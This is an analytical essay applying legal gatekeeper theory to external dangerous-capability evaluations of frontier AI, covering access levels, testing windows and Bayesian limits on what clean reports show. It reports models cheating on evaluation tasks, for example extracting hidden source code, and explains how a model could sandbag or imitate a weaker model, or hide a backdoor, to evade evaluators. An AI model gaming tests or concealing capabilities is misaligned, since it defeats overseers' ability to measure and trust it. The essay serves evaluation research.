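# Developer-Controlled Access and What External AI Evaluators Can Detect

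## What must a gatekeeper be able to detect, and who plays that part for AI?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models and test them before release for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. Many developers also let external evaluators, which are private organisations or government institutes, run tests or review the evidence. For the most part, the developer decides how long the evaluators have, which version of the model they see, what interface they use, and what else they learn about the model.

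Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that developers increasingly use evaluation results to show governments and others that a model is safe enough to release. How much weight a reassuring result deserves depends on what the evaluator could have found. Legal scholars have debated much the same problem since the 1980s with accountants, lawyers and investment banks, whom they call gatekeepers.

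### The auditor and the four conditions

The most familiar gatekeeper is the company auditor. In the United States, a publicly traded company needs a certified accountant's signature before it releases its annual report, as Van Loo (2020) explains in *The New Gatekeepers*. If the managers have falsified the accounts, the auditor can stop the fraud from reaching investors by refusing to sign, despite having neither committed it nor gained from it.

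Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such people liable for misconduct that is not their own. Gatekeeper liability, in Kraakman's sense, falls on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. Kraakman set four conditions for it, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. In slightly plainer words:

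1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Private incentives to do the gatekeeping are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer would prefer and whoever else the wrongdoer could hire.
4. They are gatekeepers "whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

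(Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent parties, who have to put up with a more suspicious accountant.)

Real auditors struggle to meet some of these requirements. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, but Van Loo points out that Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor, which limited the auditor's power to prevent violations. For AI evaluators, the last condition on the list, detection, matters most, because an evaluator who cannot see a problem has no reason to refuse to sign.

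### What the detection condition takes for granted

Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, gives an example of failed detection. Managers at Aurora Foods allegedly fooled their auditors from PricewaterhouseCoopers by disabling the accounting software and keeping another set of books. Partnoy judged that uncovering this would have been very costly for any gatekeeper, so money spent on detecting it, or on arguing afterwards about the auditors' fault, would have done society almost no good. He thought the problem extended well beyond Aurora, because gatekeepers in modern financial markets lacked the time or resources to investigate many securities issues properly.

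Cost is one part of the condition, and the ability to detect misconduct is the other. The threat of liability gives an accountant a reason to examine the ledgers more closely. This works because the accountant already has the ledgers or can decline to give an opinion without them. Zittrain explains the point using three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower alerts the authorities. A bouncer turns away parties who look bad on some simple criterion. A chaperone monitors more subtly, which is possible only because a deep, continuing relationship has taught the chaperone how the client's business works. Lawyers and accountants gain that knowledge through their ordinary work. An evaluator who tests a model for a week, through an interface the developer chose, is probably closer to a bouncer.

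Ganuza and Gómez (2005), in *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?*, put the problem into a small model. Write α for the probability that a firm is honest, x for the gatekeeper's effort, C(x) for the cost of that effort, and L(x) for the losses investors can expect from a dishonest firm, which shrink as x grows. A gatekeeper who can see that the firm is honest should spend nothing. A gatekeeper who can see that it is dishonest should keep adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it saves. Without any view of the firm's true state, the best available choice is the x that minimises

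(1 − α)L(x) + C(x),

and this comes out somewhere in between, wasting effort on honest firms and spending too little on dishonest ones. (The better the general run of firms, the less effort the formula recommends, which is small comfort when a bad one turns up.) Ganuza and Gómez then let the gatekeeper see the true state with some probability σ, which they treat as fixed and known to everybody. For frontier models that is the assumption to worry about. A good part of σ is up to the developer, since the developer grants the access.

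### What misconduct would mean for AI

Accounting fraud has a legal definition, but the most specific standard for a frontier model is often one the developer wrote. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic grades its safeguards by "AI Safety Levels". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report that accompanies a model's release), Anthropic explained that it had deployed the model under the Level 3 standard based on the tests described there. The clearest case of misconduct would then be releasing a model whose dangerous capabilities exceed the developer's own threshold, without the safeguards the developer had promised for that case.

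Misrepresenting the evidence would also count as misconduct, and is the closer parallel to false accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely lets an outsider tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Misconduct can also occur before a release, since developers first use their newest models internally for weeks or months, as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities for cyber offence, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

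"Misconduct" is a slightly unfair word for some of what an external evaluator must detect, because the developer may not know about the problem. Somebody at Aurora Foods knew about the other set of books, but a developer that honestly underestimates its model has no secret record for an evaluator to find. The evaluator has to measure something that nobody has yet measured properly. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for distrusting internal tests: developers have limited ability to anticipate what their systems could do, and commercial pressure can push safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. An external evaluator therefore needs to be able to catch both honest mistakes and concealment, and access that is enough for one may not be enough for the other.

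### The evaluators and their terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It relies mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Apollo Research focuses on deception, such as a model pursuing hidden goals. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a pandemic or build a biological weapon.

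Two government bodies do similar work: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, in classified environments according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). It has also updated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety issues that developers fixed before release.

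Ganuza and Gómez record two uses of the word "gatekeeper". The broad use covers anyone whose refusal to provide a necessary service would keep a wrongdoer out of a market. The narrower use covers intermediaries who lend their reputation to a verification. The private evaluators fit only the narrower use. OpenAI does not need METR's signature to release a model. METR once clarified publicly that nobody should regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the models it tried out in early 2023, because it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access that a proper evaluation needed.

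Access has mostly stayed at the developer's discretion since then. Evaluators usually get it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluators' work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. The CAISI agreements also leave developers some discretion. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) states that developers "may" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

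The most generous recent arrangement had the same feature. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information, and none of them had a right to approve the final report. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and each could redact that information. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships shaped these terms and how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR takes no fees, but it can lose access, much as Facebook's auditor could lose a client's fees.

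### What an evaluation consists of

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually start with a way harm could occur and turn it into tasks that a model can attempt and a person or program can score. They give the model tools, run the tasks, read what the model did, and compare the result with a threshold.

METR (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one with its safety restrictions removed), the model's raw chain of thought, a set-up guide, and answers to a questionnaire. METR ran the model on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated a lot, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and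 more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider any figure robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Four terms from this kind of work come up constantly.

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI let METR's forerunner test several early *checkpoints* (versions of the model saved during training) but not the final model, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems.

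A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A simple scaffold runs the commands the model writes, shows it the output, and lets it try again.

*Elicitation* means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. For example, a model might fail a hacking task on the first attempt, then solve it after the evaluator rewrites the instructions and allows ten attempts. The later result is better evidence of what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

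The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If a model gets a virology question wrong, its chain of thought may show whether it failed to work out the answer or worked it out and withheld it. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. It has no counterpart in accounting, because a ledger cannot hide its own contents.

Some external work doesn't involve testing the model. In March 2026, for example, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, based on an unredacted copy of the report (METR, 2026).

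### A scale for access

A developer can grant several kinds of access separately, which Charnock and colleagues sort into three groups: access to the model, information about it, and time.

Access to the model ranges from none before release, through black-box and grey-box, to white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. This access can also cover checkpoints and helpful-only models (models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests). Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as the model's probabilities for possible next words, or fine-tuning (training the model further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access adds the rest: activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input), gradients (how a result would shift if those numbers changed slightly) and unrestricted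 fine-tuning.

The information may concern training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's internal tests, or its safeguards.

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels. They wrote the levels with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in mind, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

| Level | Model access | Information (examples) | Time | Might suit |
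| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, and filters on or off | The model's standing instructions; topics excluded from training; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, control of sampling | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
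| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning, full access to filters | Adds a breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step-change, or a release that hinges on the result |

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the levels rest on public information and on one reading of a loosely worded code, so the boundaries are debatable, but the levels can still be used to classify actual cases. The access OpenAI gave METR to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box in these terms, even with its helpful extras. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for AL1, whatever else they received. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, though they considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

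They also warn against replacing one kind of access with another. More information can partly make up for a short test, but even an evaluator with the whole training dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) by querying the model.

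## How does limited access weaken a test, and can liability make up for it?

An evaluator who queries a model for a week without triggering its backdoor will truthfully report finding nothing, though triggering it once would have proved that it exists. Similarly, a model that breaks into a practice network is shown to be capable of breaking into that network, but a model that fails may lack the skill or may have been poorly elicited.

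*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence from performance. It defines a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried", so a system can fail a test and still have the competence. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) quotes an earlier version of this point from Barnett and Thiergart, that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds.

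Mahran then gives a formal argument for the worst case. Suppose a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, and perhaps more. If it also has information about how the evaluator perceives things, it can answer as a weaker model would, without its answers revealing the difference. A model that cannot distinguish two inputs must answer both the same way, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. A model can therefore hide this kind of ability but cannot fake it. Harder questions don't help against an exact imitation. Additional evidence, such as the model's internals, helps only if it distinguishes cases that the evaluator's existing evidence does not.

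There is a claim in the literature that sounds like the reverse. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti for the view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. I think both can be true

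 of the same test. Most such tests are easier than the real task, so a genuine failure is reassuring and a success proves only that the model can do the easier thing. But the failure has to be genuine, which depends on how hard the evaluator was able to push.

### What a clean report is worth

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a test wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Write s for the test's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a model that is in fact dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean report is

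0.10(1 − s) / [0.10(1 − s) + 0.90 × 0.95].

Take 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. At a sensitivity of 90%, the test misses 10 of the dangerous models and clears 855 of the safe ones, so 10 of the 865 clean reports are wrong, or about 1.2%. Weaker tests do worse:

| Sensitivity | Dangerous models missed, out of 100 | Chance of danger after a clean report | Chance of danger after a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
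| 90% | 10 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.6% | 31% |

Limited access weakens a test by lowering s. When s is 20%, a clean report lowers the estimated risk only from 10% to 8.6%, which hardly justifies the work. The report could have the same wording in all three cases, so a reader who doesn't know s cannot tell which row applies.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that tests may significantly underestimate a model, and recommends treating results as lower bounds and keeping conservative safety margins. This is sensible, but how large the margin should be depends on how much the test tends to miss.

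An evaluator can measure how often a test detects a capability by running it on a model already known to have that capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this a positive control, and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even with a good control, the measured sensitivity will be too high if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test and the control model does not.

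Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent. Five independent tests, each with 20% sensitivity, would together catch 67% of dangerous models, and five clean reports would lower the risk to about 4.5%. But five evaluators who all lack fine-tuning access will tend to miss the same models, so the fifth clean report adds little to the first.

### Counting failures

Evaluators can also ask how often a model does something harmful, instead of whether it can. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for the equivalent problem in surgery, which is how to interpret a reported complication rate of zero. If n operations have caused no complications, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

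Statisticians' rule of three comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if the true rate is p. Setting this equal to 5% gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

Kaur applies the rule to AI red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful outputs. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, the rule puts its rate of harmful answers below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is good evidence about common harms, since 299 prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a rate of 1%, but it is poor evidence about rare ones. A model that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts would have about a 95% chance of producing none in 520.

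Rare failures matter because, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out, queries after release often outnumber test queries by orders of magnitude. A failure rate of 0.5% is compatible with the clean run of 520, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate could expect five successes. The problem is worse for long tasks, because an evaluator with time for only 60 runs of an AI agent can bound the failure rate no lower than 5%, even if every run is clean.

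Even these bounds assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to produce many variants of the same prompt. On Kaur's figures, if prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.

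More importantly, the bound covers only inputs like those the evaluator tried. A model could answer every test prompt safely and still fail on almost every prompt of some other kind. If the developer's interface prevents the evaluator from trying a class of attack, such as fine-tuning away the model's refusals, no number of prompts through that interface will bound the risk from that attack.

Kaur's calculations also suggest that better access would help most by letting evaluators use more discriminating methods. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones, while on a fixed benchmark the high-risk model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000. At those rates, one unsuccessful campaign is as reassuring as about 4,400 benchmark answers without a failure. An evaluator who can choose between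 more prompts and a more discriminating method should therefore usually choose the method, but the developer's terms often restrict it.

### When the developer chooses the test

A developer that controls access has some control over s. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) model how a self-interested party uses such control. They describe a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) but must report the full outcome.

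The judge never convicts without an investigation and convicts 30% of the time with a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, or 30 guilty and 30 innocent people out of 100 defendants. The judge convicts all 60 because each has a 50% chance of being guilty, even though the judge knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

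*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for more work that applies this kind of theory to AI evaluations. A simple version swaps conviction for release. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that some authority permits a release only if the risk is 5% or less. Suppose also that the test never flags a safe model. Without a test, the authority blocks every release. With a perfect test, it permits 90% of them. The developer can do better by choosing the lowest s that satisfies

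0.10(1 − s) / [0.10(1 − s) + 0.90] ≤ 0.05,

which is 10/19, or about 53%. Out of 1,000 models, the 900 safe ones pass, and so do 47 of the 100 dangerous ones. The authority permits all 947 releases, because 47 in 947 is just under 5%.

A developer can weaken a test without anyone lying, even if the authority estimates the risk correctly. The developer doesn't need to know whether its model is dangerous. It only has to prefer a test that misses many dangerous models, which it could get by allowing fewer days of testing or withholding fine-tuning access. The test would still look credible because every model it flagged would really be dangerous.

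The authority influences the developer mainly through how much risk it tolerates. If it tolerated a risk of only 1% instead of 5%, the developer would have to accept a sensitivity of about 91%, even without a rule about access.

The example assumes that the developer cares only about release, that both sides start from the same 10%, and that the authority has no other source of information. It also assumes that the developer commits to a test in advance and discloses the result whatever it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases where this is roughly true. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused. Drug companies submit a trial's design to the regulator beforehand, and departing from it invalidates the study. A developer that can withdraw silently from an evaluation, as four companies could from METR's 2026 risk report, has made no such commitment.

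Without commitment, the outcome depends on what the audience can see. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the authority knows which test took place, and the developer can withhold results but not falsify them, the outcome is the same as with commitment. The authority then treats silence as bad news. Arieli (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, finds that the informed party can do equally well even when it gathers its evidence in private, provided that it can always run at least one experiment and the audience has a way to punish it. Blocking the release would be one way, if the audience has the power to do so.

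If no one can verify the developer's statements, the developer itself benefits from commitment. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) makes this point about the prosecutor. A prosecutor who could claim anything would always claim guilt, so the judge would stop listening.

The assumption most likely to fail for frontier models is that the authority knows how sensitive the test was. Suppose it believes s is 90% when s is actually 20%. After a clean report it will put the risk at 1.1%, when the risk is 8.2%, and it will permit 98% of releases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no one communicating with a rational audience could gain more than their prosecutor does, but that limit doesn't hold when the audience is wrong about the test. Since the public rarely sees the terms of access, this error seems a more serious worry than the careful optimisation in the example.

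### What a penalty can buy

Lawmakers who think a gatekeeper is not trying hard enough can make it pay for what it misses. To see how this interacts with access, suppose an evaluator puts in k units of effort and detects a dangerous model with probability

d = a(1 − e^(−k)).

Here a is a ceiling set by the access the developer grants. Effort brings the evaluator closer to the ceiling, with diminishing returns. Let each unit of effort cost 10 and let the expected penalty for a miss be 100, already discounted for the chance that the model is safe or that nobody discovers the miss. The evaluator then minimises

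100(1 − d) + 10k.

This is the trade-off between losses and effort that Ganuza and Gómez set up, with a ceiling added. The evaluator stops when another unit of effort saves exactly what it costs, so 100ae^(−k) = 10, and detection comes out at a − 0.1. For a penalty of 200 it is a − 0.05. Again, the numbers are only illustrations:

| Access ceiling (a) | Expected penalty for a miss | Spending on effort | Detection | Evaluator's total expected cost |
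| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 100 | 11 | 20% | 91 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 18 | 25% | 168 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 22 | 80% | 42 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 29 | 85% | 59 |

With limited access, doubling the penalty raises detection by five percentage points and nearly doubles the evaluator's expected cost. Even an infinite penalty could not raise detection above 30%. Better access raises detection to 80% at the original penalty, partly because it makes more effort worthwhile for the evaluator.

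A gentler rule would penalise the evaluator only if its effort fell below a set standard. Ganuza and Gómez argue that such general standards may be enough to motivate auditors and lawyers, even when a court cannot tell what they saw. In the example with a = 0.3, a court could demand eight units of effort. The evaluator would comply, since 80 is less than 91, but would still detect just under 30% of dangerous models.

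One objection is that the formula assumes its own conclusion by making the ceiling hard. If a clever evaluator could find most of what fine-tuning would reveal through prompting alone, effort would substitute for access and penalties would achieve more. Whether this is possible is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between capabilities. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, the ceiling on what querying can find looks very hard.

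Raising the penalty may not improve detection if the developer sets a strategically. In the earlier example of an authority that tolerates a 5% risk, the developer needs a detection rate of 53%. At a penalty of 100, the developer would grant access worth a = 0.63. At a penalty of 200, the evaluator works harder, so the developer can cut access to 0.58 and get the same 53%. The evaluator's extra work catches no more dangerous models.

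### Higher prices and narrower work

Somebody has to bear the expected cost of an evaluator's liability. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that gatekeepers facing more liability will raise their prices to cover it. When gatekeepers cannot tell clients apart, honest clients pay for the risk that dishonest ones create. If wrongdoers have more to gain from getting past the gatekeeper, they will pay the higher price, and only law-abiding clients will leave. But liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, so Hamdani argues that lawmakers have to weigh one effect against the other.

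Some evaluators, such as METR, charge no fee, so they could not raise prices to cover a penalty for misses. If such a penalty raised METR's expected costs from 91 to 168, METR would have to find more donors or stop evaluating. Evaluators with the least access would have the strongest reason to stop.

Huang (2023), in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, gives an example in which clients can negotiate how closely an auditor examines them. Half the firms are honest and gain 500 from going public, while the other half are fraudulent, gain 1,000 and cause 800 in harm. The auditor cannot tell them apart, and charges 400 for no scrutiny, 250 for light scrutiny and 210 for heavy scrutiny. The price falls with closer scrutiny because the auditor's liability falls. Honest firms choose light scrutiny, but fraudulent firms pay 400 to avoid any, which leaves society worse off than if every firm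 had received light scrutiny. If the law then sets liability 20% above the actual harm, the honest firms move to heavy scrutiny, which costs more than it is worth, and the fraudulent firms still pay to avoid scrutiny.

Similarly, a developer that expects an evaluation to go badly has the most to gain from limiting the evaluator's access, and under current arrangements it usually doesn't have to pay extra for the weaker test.

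Liability can also change which work gatekeepers are willing to do. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists as one known flaw of the system that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. Cunningham (2007) writes in *Beyond Liability* that auditors long resisted any duty to look for fraud, and that gatekeepers may fear that showing they can do a task will make them liable for it. An AI evaluator might likewise decline to look for hidden goals and report only on narrow questions it could answer without risking liability.

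Cunningham suggests rewarding effective gatekeepers instead. In the effort model, a reward of 100 for each detection has the same effect on behaviour as a penalty of 100 for each miss. At a = 0.3, the evaluator still detects 20%, but it now expects a net gain of 9 instead of a net loss of 91, so it has no reason to leave. The reward might give it a reason to raise false alarms, however, and does not change the ceiling on detection.

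### Liability as a reason to ask for more

The best argument for liability is that an evaluator facing a penalty would stop accepting bad terms. The model partly supports this. Raising access (a) from 0.3 to 0.9 saves the evaluator 49 when the penalty is 100, and 109 when it is 200. A heavier penalty therefore makes good access worth much more to the evaluator, who might refuse to start without it.

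Such a refusal would have less force than an auditor's. If an evaluator refuses, the developer can usually release the model anyway or find a less demanding evaluator. Kraakman's third condition is meant to exclude this situation. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* describes this dynamic among the outside advisers that companies hire to help them comply with the law. Managers want advisers who look strict to prosecutors and investors but are lenient, or at least not confrontational, in practice. The advisers have reason to oblige because they hope to sell more services.

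Liability would give evaluators bargaining power if developers needed their approval and every available evaluator faced similar penalties. Holding developers liable for their share of an evaluation's failure would also help. Eckstein and Shapira propose capping gatekeepers' damages and applying comparative negligence, under which a court divides a loss according to fault. If courts applied that rule to AI, a developer that had refused fine-tuning access could owe most of the damages for problems the evaluator missed.

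## How long do evaluators get, and what cannot be done in that time?

Time is the easiest limit on access to state as a number, but developers often don't disclose it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the figures public up to April 2026, quoting system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. miclchen spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals. Where the table below cites only miclchen, the figure is no more reliable than those quotations.

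Other rows have firmer support. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and OpenAI (2025) stated in the system card for o3 and o4-mini how long METR's work lasted. The most recent figure is zero. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

The table separates days of access from days of work because the two can differ a lot. CAISI's one-week window on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming.

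| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Work | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | Six days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Seven days | Not stated | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days, or "three weeks" | OpenAI; miclchen |
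| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | From 10 July, four weeks before release | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September, seven days before release | Less than a week | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | From 13 November | Eight days | miclchen |
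| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least two or three days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 2 to 9 April | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | | No window found | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | None | Ticong |
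| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | No window found | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | | No window found | | |

A model with no figure may still have been tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions assessments by outside experts but not how long they took. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation report on Claude Opus 5.5 but none on the four models in the last row.

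Both METR's and UK AISI's testing windows grew before they shrank. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days on o1-preview to about three weeks on GPT-5, then fell to two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The GPT-5 window is the only one in the table that could have reached the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most tests, and only if METR kept its access until release day. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, then to three working days, then to nothing. The two evaluators ran different tests, and the companies that disclose a window may not be typical, so the comparison is weak evidence.

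The recent refusals are still a change. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release tests left out UK AISI. Reports about two weeks later, relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, said that neither company would give UK AISI its next models. A year earlier, according to Ticong, Anthropic had described giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development. An evaluator with that kind of history could probably do more in eight days than a newcomer, because its tools would already work with the developer's systems.

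### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

According to METR's log, OpenAI provided an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025, and the next day a version that showed its chain of thought. OpenAI did not promise to discard what METR sent to the second version, which may be why METR used it for only a small share of its runs. If a developer keeps an evaluator's test questions, they could end up in a later model's training data.

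METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November, including whether training had put pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. METR's conclusions would depend on the answers. It received the most critical ones on 10 November and assumed they were true without verifying them.

METR also had to work on the scaffold. OpenAI's interface had no setting to request several candidate replies at once, so METR's scaffold used more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each action. METR raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest ever, and found that tokens beyond 5 million helped only a little. It then tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and a simple one that condenses the history of a long task. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, but the comparison was rough because METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks.

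As part of debugging, METR read many of the early checkpoint's failed runs to check whether the model lacked the skill or the task was broken. It identified seven problematic tasks, some of which assumed tools that the model didn't have. Excluding those seven tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The main runs covered 170 tasks, and METR had to repeat many of them. OpenAI supplied a second checkpoint on 7 November and confirmed on 11 November that it was the final one. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected it and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. Apart from those on the early checkpoint, all the results METR published date from after that warning.

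METR then had to check whether the model had cheated to earn its scores. It used GPT-5 to screen 385 runs, and its staff read the 27 that GPT-5 flagged and judged 14 to be real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6 hours. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November, waited for the company's communications and legal staff to approve it, and published on 19 November.

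If the window had closed after a week, on 10 November, METR would have had two checkpoints without knowing which was final, answers that had arrived that day, and no warning about the bug. If METR had been given three working days, as UK AISI was for Claude Opus 4.6, the test would have ended on 6 November, the day before the final checkpoint arrived. Extra staff would not have helped much with these delays, because METR was waiting for OpenAI.

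An evaluator who is short of time will probably keep the main runs, which produce the headline number, and drop the checks on that number. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, accounting for broken tasks raised the estimate and accounting for cheating lowered it, so an evaluator who skipped both checks could not tell whether the result was likely to be too high or too low. If METR had left out the broken tasks and counted the cheating as success, the time horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure.

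None of this changed METR's conclusion, because the model was far below the level that worried METR. METR's pessimistic projection for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was about 13 hours, and it thought the kinds of catastrophic risk it was studying would need more than 20. A factor of two would matter much more for a model close to a threshold, so a short evaluation window is most harmful for those models.

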